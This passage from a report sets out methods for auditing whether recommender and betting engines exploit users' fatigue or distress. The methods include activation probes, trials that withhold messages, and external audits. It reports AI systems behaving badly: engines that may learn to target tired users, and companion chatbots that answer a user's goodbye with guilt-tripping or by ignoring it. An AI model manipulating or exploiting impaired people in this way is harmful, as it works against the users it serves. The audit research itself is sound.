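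### Reading a state from a model's activations

If the engine is a neural network, the auditor can look for signs of a user's impairment in its activations. She runs sessions from a volunteer panel through the engine and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the activations alone whether a volunteer was exhausted or rested. She then tests the probe on people whose sessions were not used to train it. This method does not work on an engine that only keeps a range of values for each action, because it has no activations.

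A high score can be less impressive than it looks. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) used probes to identify chatbot users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a model's activations. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tried to predict the same characteristics from the words and letter patterns in the conversations, without using the model.

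| Characteristic | Published probe | Wording alone |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% |
| Education | 96% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% |

Language models had written the conversations to reflect each characteristic, so the text itself contained clues to it. The chatbot may have formed a representation of its users, but the probes' accuracy does not show that it did.

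Garg suggests judging a probe between a floor, which is what simple inputs can predict, and a ceiling, which is what all the inputs together can predict:

share of headroom = (probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

Suppose the hour alone identifies exhausted sessions with 70% accuracy, the best classifier using every input reaches 80%, and a probe of the engine reaches 72%. The probe achieves only a fifth of the best classifier's improvement over the hour alone, and most of the probe's accuracy could come from information about the time of day.

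Several recent studies have detected users' emotions from the activations of language models. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) identified a message's emotion category with 63.6% accuracy in a small Llama model, and *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) could still detect the emotion hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) into the model's reply.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, took more care to rule out wording as the explanation. In one test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the user said they had taken Tylenol for back pain, and the researchers changed only the number of milligrams. The emotion-related activations changed with the dose, so the model was responding to more than emotional words. The model had separate representations for the current speaker's emotion and the other party's, but these mostly reflected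 the emotion relevant to the current piece of text. The researchers also looked for a lasting record of someone's unexpressed emotion. Their probe did well on the training dialogues, but in ordinary documents it picked out passages with little emotional content.

An auditor should examine several points in a conversation, including the moment just before the reply. Even if the auditor does not detect the user's distress at one point, the model can still use information about it from earlier messages. Sofroniew and colleagues did not study fatigue, but they presume that models represent it.

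Work on recommenders has concentrated on customers' habits. In *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026) treat each user embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a customer's history, as a weighted sum of a few patterns, such as 0.7 of "dog lover" and 0.3 of "new parent". They recover the patterns with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each embedding from a small number of components, and use a language model to name them. In a test with 100,000 invented shoppers, the method recovered most of the 75 known patterns.

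An auditor could use this to search for a pattern such as "deposits again after losing", without labelling any customer in advance. However, Kozaczuk and colleagues at Amazon do not analyse changes over time. The auditor could recalculate the embeddings every evening, but months of history would probably outweigh one bad night. *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025) offers a more promising method for detecting passing states, because it examines recommenders that process a customer's actions in order. When the researchers adjusted the features they found, the recommendations changed in ways that fitted their interpretation of those features.

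### Removing the state from the activations

The model may not use a vulnerability that appears in a late layer or throughout the network, although Strümke and colleagues suggest that the auditor can assume it does. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) points out that a probe can sometimes beat chance even on meaningless noise, which a model is unlikely to use. It proposes erasing the information and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

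In the betting app, the auditor would find the direction in the activations that best separates exhausted sessions from rested ones and remove it. She would then train another probe on what was left, remove the direction it used, and repeat this until no simple probe could tell the two kinds of session apart. If the engine then sent fewer bonuses in exhausted sessions than before, its decisions had depended on something she removed.

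Removing any direction might damage the engine, so the auditor should also remove the same number of random directions from another copy. *The Pain Axis* (2026) used this control in a study of how language models represent pain. Exhaustion and free time probably also overlap in the activations, so removing one may remove part of the other, and the random directions would not address this. If removing only a "free time" direction has the same effect on the bonuses as removing the exhaustion direction, she has not shown that exhaustion matters.

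A lack of change is also weak evidence. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found that language models spread emotional information across many neurons and layers, with much repetition, so the behaviour may persist after one direction is removed. The behaviour must also be present before the removal. *The Pain Axis* cautions that its null results may reveal little, because its models showed no distress on neutral prompts before the researchers removed anything. The auditor should therefore use sessions in which the engine sent a bonus.

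### Changing the reward

Changing the engine's inputs and activations can show what it responds to. To test whether the engine relies on impairment, the auditor has to change the reward so that impaired people are no more profitable than others.

She first estimates how often customers deposit after a message when they are exhausted and when they are rested, on otherwise similar occasions. If the rates are 12% and 6%, she counts each deposit that follows a message to an exhausted customer as half a deposit. She counts deposits made without a message in full, assuming that exhausted and rested customers make them equally often. She then retrains the engine on the adjusted reward and a control copy on the original reward.

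In the earlier example, a message has an average uplift of 4.0 points at night and 2.4 by day. The table shows what the uplift might be after the adjustment if the night-time advantage comes from fatigue, from free time, or from both.

| Source of the advantage | Night, original reward | Day, original reward | Night, adjusted | Day, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | 4.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
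| Free time | 4.0 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Both | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

In the top row, the night no longer has any advantage, so the engine's timing should move. In the middle row, exhausted customers respond no more than rested customers with the same amount of free time, so there is nothing to adjust and the timing stays the same. This test can distinguish two explanations that the original deposits could not.

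In the bottom row, half of the night-time advantage came from fatigue, but an engine with only one message to send would still send it at night, because 3.0 is more than 2.2. An auditor who looked only at the timing would find no change and might conclude that the engine did not rely on impairment. She should also compare the values the two engines assign to each time of day.

The test's accuracy depends on the detector of exhaustion. Suppose fatigue explains the whole advantage, and the auditor uses the detector described earlier, which flags 70% of impaired sessions and correctly leaves 80% of the others unflagged. If she assigns flagged sessions the rate for unflagged ones at the same hour, the adjusted uplift is about 3.1 points at night and 2.2 by day. The advantage shrinks by only about 42%, so she would badly underestimate how much the engine relied on fatigue.

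The test can also produce a false positive. If the detector mostly flags people who have free time, the auditor will reduce the credit for their deposits too, and the timing of messages may shift even though exhaustion had no effect on anyone. She therefore needs to compare exhausted customers with rested ones who have about as much free time. She also needs enough records of daytime messages for the retrained engine to learn their value.

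This test resembles the formal account of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. In its simplest definition, an agent intends an outcome if a different action would be just as good once it was guaranteed to produce that outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway. An observer can infer an intention by fixing an outcome and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

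In one of the paper's examples, a recommender can show a comedy, a drama or something addictive. The user watches anything addictive and anything that matches her taste, so always showing addictive material earns the maximum reward. The paper also describes a hypothetical user who watches only what matches her taste. An optimal recommender would have to stop showing her addictive material. The adjusted reward is meant to change the betting app's behavior in the same way, by making an exhausted customer worth no more than a rested one. A fixed copy of the engine cannot adapt to the new reward, so the auditor has to retrain it.

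Under the paper's definition, however, an agent cannot intend something it has no power to influence. An engine that waits for customers to become exhausted may therefore rely completely on their exhaustion without intending it. The definition applies more directly to inducement, and it supports the test suggested earlier, in which the auditor retrains the engine in a simulation where its messages cannot affect how tired anyone gets.

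She would have to make sure that she had changed nothing else. In another of the paper's examples, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. It is more likely that naming the explosive led the model to detect the danger than that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, which is what the test implies if taken literally. Similarly, a simulation that made sure the customer was tired by keeping her in the app all evening would also change how many bets she places, and the engine might drop the 11 p.m. free bets because of that.

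## Randomised experiments on live users

An offline copy of the engine cannot show how customers react to its messages, so someone has to vary what real people receive. The gambling opt-out trial did this only once for each person, so it could estimate only the average effect of messages. To test whether a message has more effect on exhausted customers than on rested ones, an auditor has to vary the messages each customer gets from night to night.

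### Randomising every message

Researchers who develop health apps do this with a *micro-randomised trial*. At each decision point, a moment when the app could send something, the software randomises whether to send it. *Sample Size Calculations for Micro-randomized Trials in mHealth* (2015), an early account of the design, notes that one participant may have hundreds or thousands of decision points. *Estimating Causal Effects for Binary Outcomes Using Per-Decision Inverse Probability Weighting* (2023) gives the example of an exercise trial that randomised every five minutes for 90 days.

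Researchers randomise whether to send a message at each moment, so the difference in outcomes between moments with and without a message is the uplift. If they record each person's state just before the random draw, they can calculate the uplift separately for each state.

A good model for the auditor comes from NeCamp, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns*. They followed 1,565 doctors in their first year of training, when depression is several times more common than in the general population. Every week for 26 weeks, the software randomly assigned each intern to notifications about mood, activity or sleep, or to none. In a notification week, the intern had a 50% chance each day of getting one. Interns rated their mood every evening and wore Fitbits. The researchers then fitted the model

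this week's mood = a0X + a1M + b0Z + b1ZM

where M is the intern's average mood the week before, Z is 1 in a notification week and 0 otherwise, and X stands for other facts known before the random draw. The uplift is b0 + b1M, so b1 is the change in uplift for each extra point of earlier mood. They estimated b1 at −0.052, which means that notifications did more for interns who had been feeling worse. They found the same pattern for sleep and activity.

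| Previous week's daily average | Effect of a week of notifications |
|---|---|
| Mood score of 3 | Mood 0.19 points higher |
| Mood score of 9 | Mood 0.12 points lower |
| 5 hours' sleep | 8 minutes more sleep |
| 8 hours' sleep | 5 minutes less sleep |
| 5,625 steps | 165 more steps |
| 12,100 steps | 60 fewer steps |

On average, notifications slightly lowered interns' mood, so reporting only the average would have missed the benefit to interns whose mood was low. The effects were small, mostly 0.05 to 0.15 standard deviations, and differed little by gender or history of depression. The result for steps depended on how the researchers filled in missing data.

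An auditor of the betting app would have to randomise every session instead of every week, because a customer can be exhausted on Tuesday and fine on Wednesday. The model also uses last week's mood without separating interns who are low every week from those who had an unusually bad week, so she should measure each customer's state against that customer's own average.

The estimate also depends on how often the trial sends messages. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) explains that a micro-randomised trial measures the effect of one more message on people who have already been through the trial's schedule. If the trial sends three offers a night and the real engine sends one a week, customers in the trial may be tired of offers, and the estimate may not apply to the real engine.

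The trial also would not randomise the customers' states, so free time could still explain a difference in uplift. The auditor could compare sessions at the same hour with similar recent activity, and could also randomly add a ten-minute pause before deposits go through. If the pause removed most of the extra deposits on exhausted nights but few of those on rested nights with as much free time, free time would be a poor explanation for the difference.

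### Getting enough of the right moments

Impaired moments may be rare, so an ordinary micro-randomised trial could send few messages during them. Dempsey, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *The stratified micro-randomized trial design*, address this by setting a target average number of messages for each state. They designed their method for a ten-day study of people trying to quit smoking, in which chest and wrist sensors classify each person as stressed or not stressed every minute. The messages are reminders to do a relaxation exercise, and each person should get an average of 1.5 a day while stressed and 1.5 while not stressed. People spend far fewer minutes stressed than not, so the software raises the odds of a reminder during stress. It records the odds, and the researchers correct for them in the analysis.

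In the study by Dempsey and colleagues, someone who has just received a reminder cannot get another for an hour, while someone who has not may get one ten minutes later. Simply comparing the two would therefore partly measure the effect of a reminder now against one slightly later. They instead compare sending one reminder and then none for an hour with sending none for the whole hour. The betting app counts deposits for 24 hours, so its auditor would have to compare a night with only one offer to a night with none.

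Quotas do not help if the detector fails. Vinci, Sutton and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Effects of a Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation*, used the same kind of sensors with 38 smokers. They planned to randomise messages at moments of strong negative emotion and while people were smoking. Despite extensive testing beforehand, the software did not detect those moments as planned, so they could analyse only the calmer and smoke-free ones. An auditor with this problem would learn only about rested customers, not exhausted ones.

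Two Australian trials relied on surveys instead. *GamblingLess* (Dowling, Merkouris and colleagues, 2025) describes an app that sent three surveys a day for 28 days to 192 people who wanted help with their gambling. When someone reported a strong craving, low confidence in resisting, or high hopes for what gambling would do for them, the app randomly offered or withheld a short exercise. Participants answered only 32% of the surveys. The exercises had no detectable effect on gambling in the next few hours, though the researchers think there may have been too few gambling episodes to detect one. *Gambling Habit Hacker Mobile App for Adult Gamblers* (Rodda, Merkouris and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial with 174 gamblers. It found no momentary effect on whether they kept to their spending limits, although unplanned spending was lower when the researchers pooled each day's surveys.

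These trials show that researchers can randomise messages at moments of craving. But the messages offered help, so the results give little evidence of how the same people would have responded to a free bet.

### Testing the policy itself

A micro-randomised trial replaces the engine's choices with random ones, so it measures how customers respond but not how the engine uses those responses. To test how the engine uses them, the auditor can randomly assign customers to three groups that each get the same number of messages.

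One group gets the engine's full policy. Another gets a state-blind policy, which could be the same engine retrained to use the customer's habits over the previous month but no data from tonight. A third group gets messages at random times when customers are normally awake and using their phones, because a policy that also sent messages at 4 a.m. would do badly just because people were asleep.

Suppose customers are impaired at 20% of the possible times, and a message adds 6 points to the chance of a deposit when they are impaired and 2 when they are not. Suppose also that they later regret 40% of the extra deposits they make when impaired and 20% of the others. The results might look like this:

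| Per 1,000 messages | Full policy | State-blind policy | Random timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages in impaired states | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Extra deposits | 40 | 32 | 28 |
| Extra deposits later regretted | 14 | 10 | 8 |

This is the most worrying pattern. The engine uses information about tonight to reach more impaired people and gains eight deposits, and customers regret half of them. Free time alone could explain the extra deposits, but it wouldn't obviously explain the higher rate of regret. To measure regret, the auditor would give depositors from every group the follow-up survey described earlier. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) gives a method for estimating such delayed effects in micro-randomised trials.

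If the state-blind policy also sent 500 messages in impaired states, the customers' usual habits would explain the overlap, and the engine would not need to detect their state that night. The company might still be profiting from tired people by sending messages at times when they are usually tired, and the comparison with random timing would show how much it gained. If the full policy reached more impaired people but earned no more than the state-blind one, the engine would probably not be relying on their impairment. It might be experimenting, or following a pattern that used to be profitable.

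If the full policy earned more but customers in all three groups regretted the same share of deposits, good timing would be the more likely explanation, as long as the survey reached the people with regrets. If all three policies sent the same share of their messages to customers in impaired states, the auditor would have no sign of differential treatment for the state she measured.

The same experiment can test for inducement. Customers are assigned to groups at random, so if those under the full policy have more exhausted evenings than the others, the policy is probably causing the extra ones. A fourth group that receives no messages would show whether messages of any kind keep people up.

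Bell, Garnett and colleagues (2023), in *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App*, combined the two types of trial. They studied Drink Less, a British app for people who want to drink less alcohol. At 8 p.m. each day for 30 days, the app randomised whether each of 349 users received a message. Users opened the app within the hour on 3.6% of evenings without a message and on 12% to 13% of evenings with one. Within 24 hours, the figures were 28% and about 35%. The gap shrank from about nine percentage points in the first hour to seven over the whole day, which suggests that some people only opened the app earlier than they would have anyway. An engine with a short reward window would be rewarded for those openings too.

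Bell and colleagues also assigned smaller groups to a fixed daily message or no messages at all. Half of the users had stopped using the app after 11 days with random messages, 11 with the fixed message and 7 with none, a difference that was not statistically significant. A large effect in the next hour may add up to little over a month, so an auditor who knew only the hourly effect could easily overestimate a policy's overall effect. But the groups were too small to rule out a useful difference. The researchers had hoped for 2,000 users but analysed 566, partly because 40% of those they invited did not consent.

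### How many sessions it takes

The auditor's main question in a micro-randomised trial is whether the uplift is larger in impaired sessions than in others. Suppose 10% of customers deposit without a message in either state, while 16% of impaired customers and 12% of the others deposit with one. The uplifts are 6 and 2 points, so she is looking for a gap of 4. She has four cells to fill: impaired or not, with a message or without. The number of sessions she needs in each is roughly

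(1.96 + 0.84)² × sum of p(1 − p) ÷ gap²

where p is the deposit rate in each cell. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (80% power). The sum of p(1 − p) over the four cells is 0.42, so she needs 7.84 × 0.42 ÷ 0.04², or roughly 2,100 sessions in each cell and 8,400 altogether. If she only wanted to know whether messages work on impaired people, about 490 sessions in each of two cells would be enough. This is why a trial can be large enough to show that messages work and still too small to show when they work best.

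The imperfect detector described earlier shrinks the 4-point gap to about 1.5. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so she would need about seven times as many sessions, or about 14,000 in each cell. The detector flags 30% of sessions, so she would have to screen about 93,000 to find 28,000 that are flagged. With a mood detector that has an AUROC of 0.60, she would need about a hundred times the original number of sessions.

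Repeated sessions from the same person raise the total again. Some customers respond to offers much more than others, so twenty sessions from one customer are less informative than one session from each of twenty customers. A common correction multiplies the sample by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of sessions per customer and ρ measures how alike one customer's sessions are in their response to messages. With 20 sessions each and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, and the 14,000 becomes about 27,000. That is around 5,500 customers in total. A large betting company could collect the data quickly, but a volunteer panel would struggle. Dowling and colleagues collected 5,116 surveys in their entire trial. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) gives a fuller method for trials with yes-or-no outcomes and several kinds of message.

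An auditor comparing whole policies needs far less data to detect differential treatment than to detect its effect on deposits. In the table above, the full policy sends 50% of its messages in impaired states and the state-blind policy sends 30%. With an accurate detector, about 90 messages from each group would be enough to detect that difference. But if the engine sends messages in 18% of sessions, deposits differ by only about 0.14 points per session, and the auditor would need around 700,000 sessions in each group.

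A large sample also makes a negative result more useful. *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* reports a trial with 187,517 decision points in patients with high blood pressure. Activity messages did not detectably change how far people walked in the next hour, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an increase of more than about 4%. The null results of the two gambling trials do not rule out nearly as much.

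### The bedtime reminders

The sleep-reminder campaign studied by Luo and colleagues is the closest published experiment to a live test of a learning system on tired people. A Chinese video platform with over 400 million daily users ran it from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos of celebrities reminding users to sleep. It stopped the boost for each user once one reminder had appeared, so the boost added at most one video to a feed of about 400 a day.

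Among the 200,000 users in the analysis, 18.5% of the boosted group got a reminder, a short video telling them to go to bed, compared with 2.3% of the control group. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign and total use rose by 2.18%, but these averages include the many people who never got a reminder. Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93% among those who got one because of the boost, a surprisingly large effect for one short video.

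After the campaign ended, total use stayed nearly 1% higher for six weeks and then became indistinguishable from the control group's, but late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. The true effects may be larger, because both groups' behaviour trained the same recommender, so some of what it learned from the boosted users probably changed the control group's feeds. For the same reason, an auditor who compares three policies should have the company train a separate copy of the recommender for each group.

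Luo and colleagues tested their explanation, that the recommender had underestimated people's interest in celebrities, by scoring 38 video categories on how often each had appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign. Categories with higher scores gained a larger share of recommendations, but the increase in the share of recommended videos that people played was not clearly related to the scores. If the reminders had simply worked as adverts for celebrities, people should have become keener on related videos in particular. The researchers therefore think the recommender changed and got better at matching videos to people.

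Some of their results fit this explanation less well. Celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by only 0.6% over the following eight weeks, while the share for games rose by 3.9% and the share for astrology by 3.0%. The researchers calculated these shares over whole days, although the recommender takes the time of day into account. If late-night feeds contain more games than daytime ones, people who stayed up later would have seen more games even if the recommender had learned nothing about their tastes. The researchers expected the biggest changes among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity material. Their estimates had that pattern, but the differences between groups were within the margin of error.

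### Tastes or tiredness

The recommender might instead have learned which videos people are too tired to stop watching at 2 a.m. This would also raise late-night use, keep it high after the campaign and increase the share of recommended videos that people played. Luo and colleagues treat that increase as a sign of better matching, but viewers who were too tired to stop would also contribute to it.

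The timing does not show which explanation is right either. By the last two weeks, late-night use was still about 4% higher, while total use was not detectably higher. A newly discovered taste could explain this pattern, even though it should also raise daytime viewing. Late-night use is only part of the total, so an increase of this size could be undetectable there, and the recommender might have applied a taste it discovered at night mostly at night. The researchers had no data on sleep, tiredness or regret, and their published results cannot distinguish the two explanations. They say that the effect on users' welfare remains an open question.

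To help test whether tiredness explains the lasting rise in use, the platform could boost the same videos between 1 and 5 p.m. for another random group. If use also rose lastingly in that group, tiredness would not be necessary to explain the effect. If only the night-time boost produced a lasting rise, the researchers would still have to separate tiredness from other features of the night, such as free time and being alone.

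Researchers could recruit users who wear sleep trackers, insert games and celebrity videos into their feeds at random, and compare how much each person watches at the same hour after a short night's sleep and after a long one. If a user watches the videos equally after both, the recommender has probably identified a lasting preference. If she watches much more when short of sleep, the recommender could increase her viewing by targeting her when she is tired, but the researchers would still have to check whether it had learned to do so. They could also ask her at the start of a session when she plans to stop, and ask her the next day whether she is glad she stayed up.

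### Sending offers to impaired people

The health trials sent people advice, but a trial of the betting app would send deposit offers to people the auditor believes are impaired. In the calculation above, sending a message in 2,100 impaired sessions would produce about 126 extra deposits. If customers regret 40% of them, the trial would cause about 50 regretted deposits. With the imperfect detector and 14,000 flagged sessions, it would cause about 190.

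The company could fairly say that its engine would have sent some of these offers anyway, but a quota for impaired states would add others. Consent does not fully solve the problem, because a gambler who knows that a trial will send her free bets when she is exhausted may behave differently, and the people most at risk may be the least able to judge whether to join. Bell and colleagues told participants about their trial and let them leave at any time, but that is easier when the message is a reminder to fill in a drinking diary.

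A safer design only withholds messages, so nobody gets an offer that the engine would not have sent. The engine chooses its messages as usual, and the software cancels a random half of them just before they go out. The auditor then compares deposits and regret after sent and cancelled messages, separately for impaired and rested sessions. This gives the same four cells as before, so the sample-size calculation still applies.

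The company should record each cancelled message as "no message", or the engine will lower its estimate of how well its messages work. It should also prevent the engine from sending a replacement an hour later, or the auditor will measure the effect of delaying a message instead of withholding it. The company should not cancel messages that suggest a break or offer support.

Withholding messages can also produce a form of state-blind policy. In the earlier log, the engine sent messages in 90 of 300 impaired sessions and 180 of 1,200 others. For one group of customers, the software cancels half of the messages in impaired sessions, which leaves 45 there and 180 elsewhere, a rate of 15% in both. For another group, it cancels one message in six at random, which leaves 75 and 150. Both groups get 225 messages, so a difference in deposits or regret would come from which messages the software cancelled.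 If the uplifts are 6 points in impaired sessions and 2 points in others, the groups would differ by only 1.2 deposits per 1,500 sessions, and the auditor would need over two million sessions in each group to detect the difference.

The main limitation of cancelling messages is that the auditor learns nothing about the moments when the engine sent none. If it never writes to rested customers at 1 a.m., she cannot learn how they would have responded. She could ask the company to send a few extra messages to customers who appear rested. This is less risky than sending more to those who appear exhausted, but an imperfect detector would still classify some exhausted people as rested.

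## Audits from outside the company, including tests of chatbots

If a company refuses to share its logs or a copy of its model, or to let anyone cancel its messages, researchers can pose as customers, recruit real ones, buy advertisements or talk to the product themselves. These methods show how a system behaves, and some let researchers change its inputs, but they don't reveal its reward or training.

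### Test accounts

The National Consumers League collected betting notifications by opening accounts. An auditor testing whether a system treats people differently needs accounts that match in everything except the feature she is studying.

Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, ran such a test on TikTok in December 2025 to see whether it complied with the EU ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling. They created pairs of automated accounts, one aged 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21, with the same gender, location and interest. For a day, each account searched for its topic and watched, liked and saved matching videos. It then used TikTok for an hour a day for ten days. Both accounts in a pair ran at the same time, so the time of day could not explain a difference between them.

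The six accounts in the analysis saw 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 contained some form of advertising. The researchers measured profiling as the difference between the share of an account's advertising that matched its interest and the share on that same topic seen by accounts of the same age with other interests. For advertisements that companies had bought from TikTok, the difference was 10 to 16 percentage points for adults. The minors saw only 28 of these, with no consistent pattern. For promotional videos that earned TikTok no direct payment, most of them unlabelled, the difference was 84 to 93 points for minors. Of the 148 such videos shown to the 16-year-old interested in beauty, 92% were about beauty, compared with 6% of those shown to the other two minors.

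These results show that the feed follows a minor's interests, but an account that likes only beauty videos would probably get more beauty videos of every kind, commercial or not. The researchers dropped a fourth pair of accounts, interested in politics, because it drifted into AI-generated satire and Pakistani politics, and their software struggled to classify the videos. Each combination of age and interest had only one account, and the statistical tests treat every advertisement as separate evidence, although a few early videos can influence everything an account sees later. An auditor should run several accounts in each condition and base the margin of error on the number of accounts.

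Passing states are harder to test than age, which each account declares once, at registration. If one account runs at 6 p.m. and the other at 1 a.m., they will receive different videos and advertisements even if the system infers nothing about their users' states. The auditor could instead run both at 1 a.m., with one active on and off since seven the previous morning and the other only since late afternoon. Swapping these roles at random from night to night would balance out any lasting difference between the accounts. The auditor could then add other signs one at a time, such as longer pauses, mistyped words or a search for "can't sleep". Because that search also shows an interest in sleep, the other account should search for something like "best mattress".

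Scripts imitate fatigue poorly. Real tiredness slows typing only slightly, so the auditor must choose between a faint signal and an exaggerated one. She may also leave out the combination of signs the system uses. Most importantly, a script lacks a tired person's impaired judgement. A script that accepts every offer on "tired" nights may teach the system the pattern she is looking for. If it never accepts one, the system may learn to stop making offers on those nights.

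New accounts also lack the months of history that a system may rely on, and platforms try to ban automated users. A betting app would probably require identity checks and real deposits too. Equal treatment of the two accounts would therefore not show that the system ignores real exhaustion.

### Volunteers who share what they see

Volunteers' tiredness is real, so auditors don't have to simulate it with a script. Volunteers can install a browser extension that records what a site shows them, and answer a brief question about their mood or tiredness before each session.

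Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Audits*, built Intervenr, a tool that records what people see in their browsers and can change it. For a week, it recorded the advertisements shown to participants. In the second week, it paired participants at random and replaced each person's advertisements with their partner's. This disrupted the targeting but kept each set of advertisements realistic. Among the 244 people who finished, average interest in the advertisements fell from 3.89 to 2.74 on a seven-point scale, and the average rating of how well the advertisements represented them fell from 4.10 to 2.77.

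Participants also seemed to get used to their partner's advertisements, rating them about 17% more interesting after a week than before the swap. Lam and colleagues suggest that much of the success of targeting may come from familiarity. Their evidence is modest, since they found no significant overall change in interest between the two surveys when they modeled both kinds of advertisement together. An auditor should still consider familiarity, since a customer may respond well to late-night offers simply because she has seen so many of them.

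To study passing states, the auditor could have the extension replace the advertisements on a random half of a person's tired nights with ones the platform had chosen for her at the same hour on a rested night. Her lasting interests would be the same, so the swap would mainly break any match between the advertisements and her current state. Clicks would be too rare to be a good measure, because Intervenr's participants clicked on only 123 of about 315,000 advertisements. The auditor could instead ask her the next day which advertisements had tempted her and whether she regretted buying anything.

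An auditor can test feeds in a similar way. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) describes an extension for Twitter/X that can make the site show posts in chronological order instead of the algorithm's order. A chronological feed cannot respond to the reader's state, so it is close to a state-blind policy. The auditor could switch volunteers between the two feeds at random. The algorithm will probably keep people reading longer on any night, so she would need to check whether it adds more time on tired nights than on rested ones.

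Volunteers differ from other users. For *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023) recruited 132 Facebook users and tried hard to balance the panel, but two thirds were younger than Generation X, compared with a third of the American population, and 61% had a degree, compared with 33%. Lam and colleagues offered places to 600 people, of whom 402 completed the set-up and 244 finished the study.

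Comparing each volunteer with herself removes some of this bias but doesn't fill in the missing evenings. Both tools recorded only what people saw in desktop browsers. An exhausted person may well be scrolling on her phone in bed, so the recordings could miss the sessions the auditor wants to study.

Even a complete record of what people saw would not show who was responsible. Suppose a volunteer sees more gambling advertisements on nights when she is tired. The gambling company may have paid for late-night slots, or the platform may have picked her out of a large audience. Rival advertisers may have run out of budget by midnight. She may also have looked up betting odds an hour earlier.

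Ali, Goetzen and colleagues also collected Facebook's explanations of how advertisers had chosen their audiences, which helped distinguish the advertisers' choices from the effects of Facebook's delivery system. They looked for advertisements that people found problematic, including scams, clickbait and promotions for sensitive products such as online slot machines. Of the 132 participants, 36 received 80% of the deceptive advertisements. For 22% of the problematic advertisements, the advertiser had specified no particular audience, yet some demographic groups still saw more of them. The researchers concluded that Facebook's delivery system was partly responsible. That system may have been responding to users' earlier clicks, so the users' own behaviour may also have been a cause.

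### Buying advertisements to find out who chose the moment

An auditor who buys the advertisements herself knows exactly what the advertiser asked for, but the platform still has a lot of choice over who sees them. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) explains that an advertiser's budget is usually too small to reach everyone in the audience it selects, so Facebook decides who in that audience will see the advertisement. It chooses people in a way that serves both the advertiser's goal, such as clicks, and Facebook's own, such as keeping people on the site.

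For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on Facebook advertisements to study these decisions. They gave the advertisements identical targeting and changed one thing at a time. The same advertisement reached an audience more than 55% male with a very low budget and less than 45% male with a high one, probably because other advertisers were bidding more for women and the cheap campaigns lost those auctions. Content had a much larger effect. Bodybuilding advertisements could reach an audience over 80% male, and cosmetics advertisements one over 90% female.

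To test whether Facebook was reacting to the people who clicked first, the researchers made their images more than 98% transparent, so that people saw only a blank white square while Facebook's software could still read the picture. Delivery still varied with the hidden image. Viewers could not have caused this, so Facebook's software had probably classified the images and predicted who would respond to them.

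The same thing happened with real job advertisements. With identical targeting, advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, while those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female. Because such a gap could partly reflect who is qualified for each job, Imana and Korolova compared advertisements for similar jobs at companies that employed different proportions of men and women. They found a gender gap on Facebook that qualifications could not justify, but found none on LinkedIn.

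An auditor could use the same approach to study timing. She would buy two advertisements, one for an instant loan and one for a loan that arrives the next day, with the same audience, budget and all-day schedule. Both would face much the same competition, so if the platform showed the instant loan later at night, the cause would have to be the advertisement's content or how people responded to it. She could then use near-transparent versions to test whether the platform had predicted the response.

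To separate fatigue from free time, the auditor would also need to know how tired the viewers were. Facebook lets advertisers upload lists of people they want to reach, so she could direct both advertisements at consenting volunteers who report their tiredness each evening. She would then compare tired and rested volunteers who were online at the same hour.

This method works only where outsiders can buy ad space. The betting app sends its own promotions to its own customers, so an auditor cannot place a test message in its engine.

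### When users say goodbye

Chatbots are easier to test from outside because the auditor can write one side of the conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. Between 11% and 23% of real conversations from three other sources included a goodbye. A goodbye gives an app a clear signal that it is about to lose the user's attention.

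The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. After four exchanges, the simulated user said goodbye. The researchers counted the app's reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss by leaving, or ignored the goodbye. The rate of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, had none. The average was 37.4% for the first five apps, or about 31% with Flourish included.

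De Freitas and colleagues tested whether these replies work by having 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and could then leave or continue. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Extra time (seconds) | Intention to stop using the app (out of 100) |
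|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
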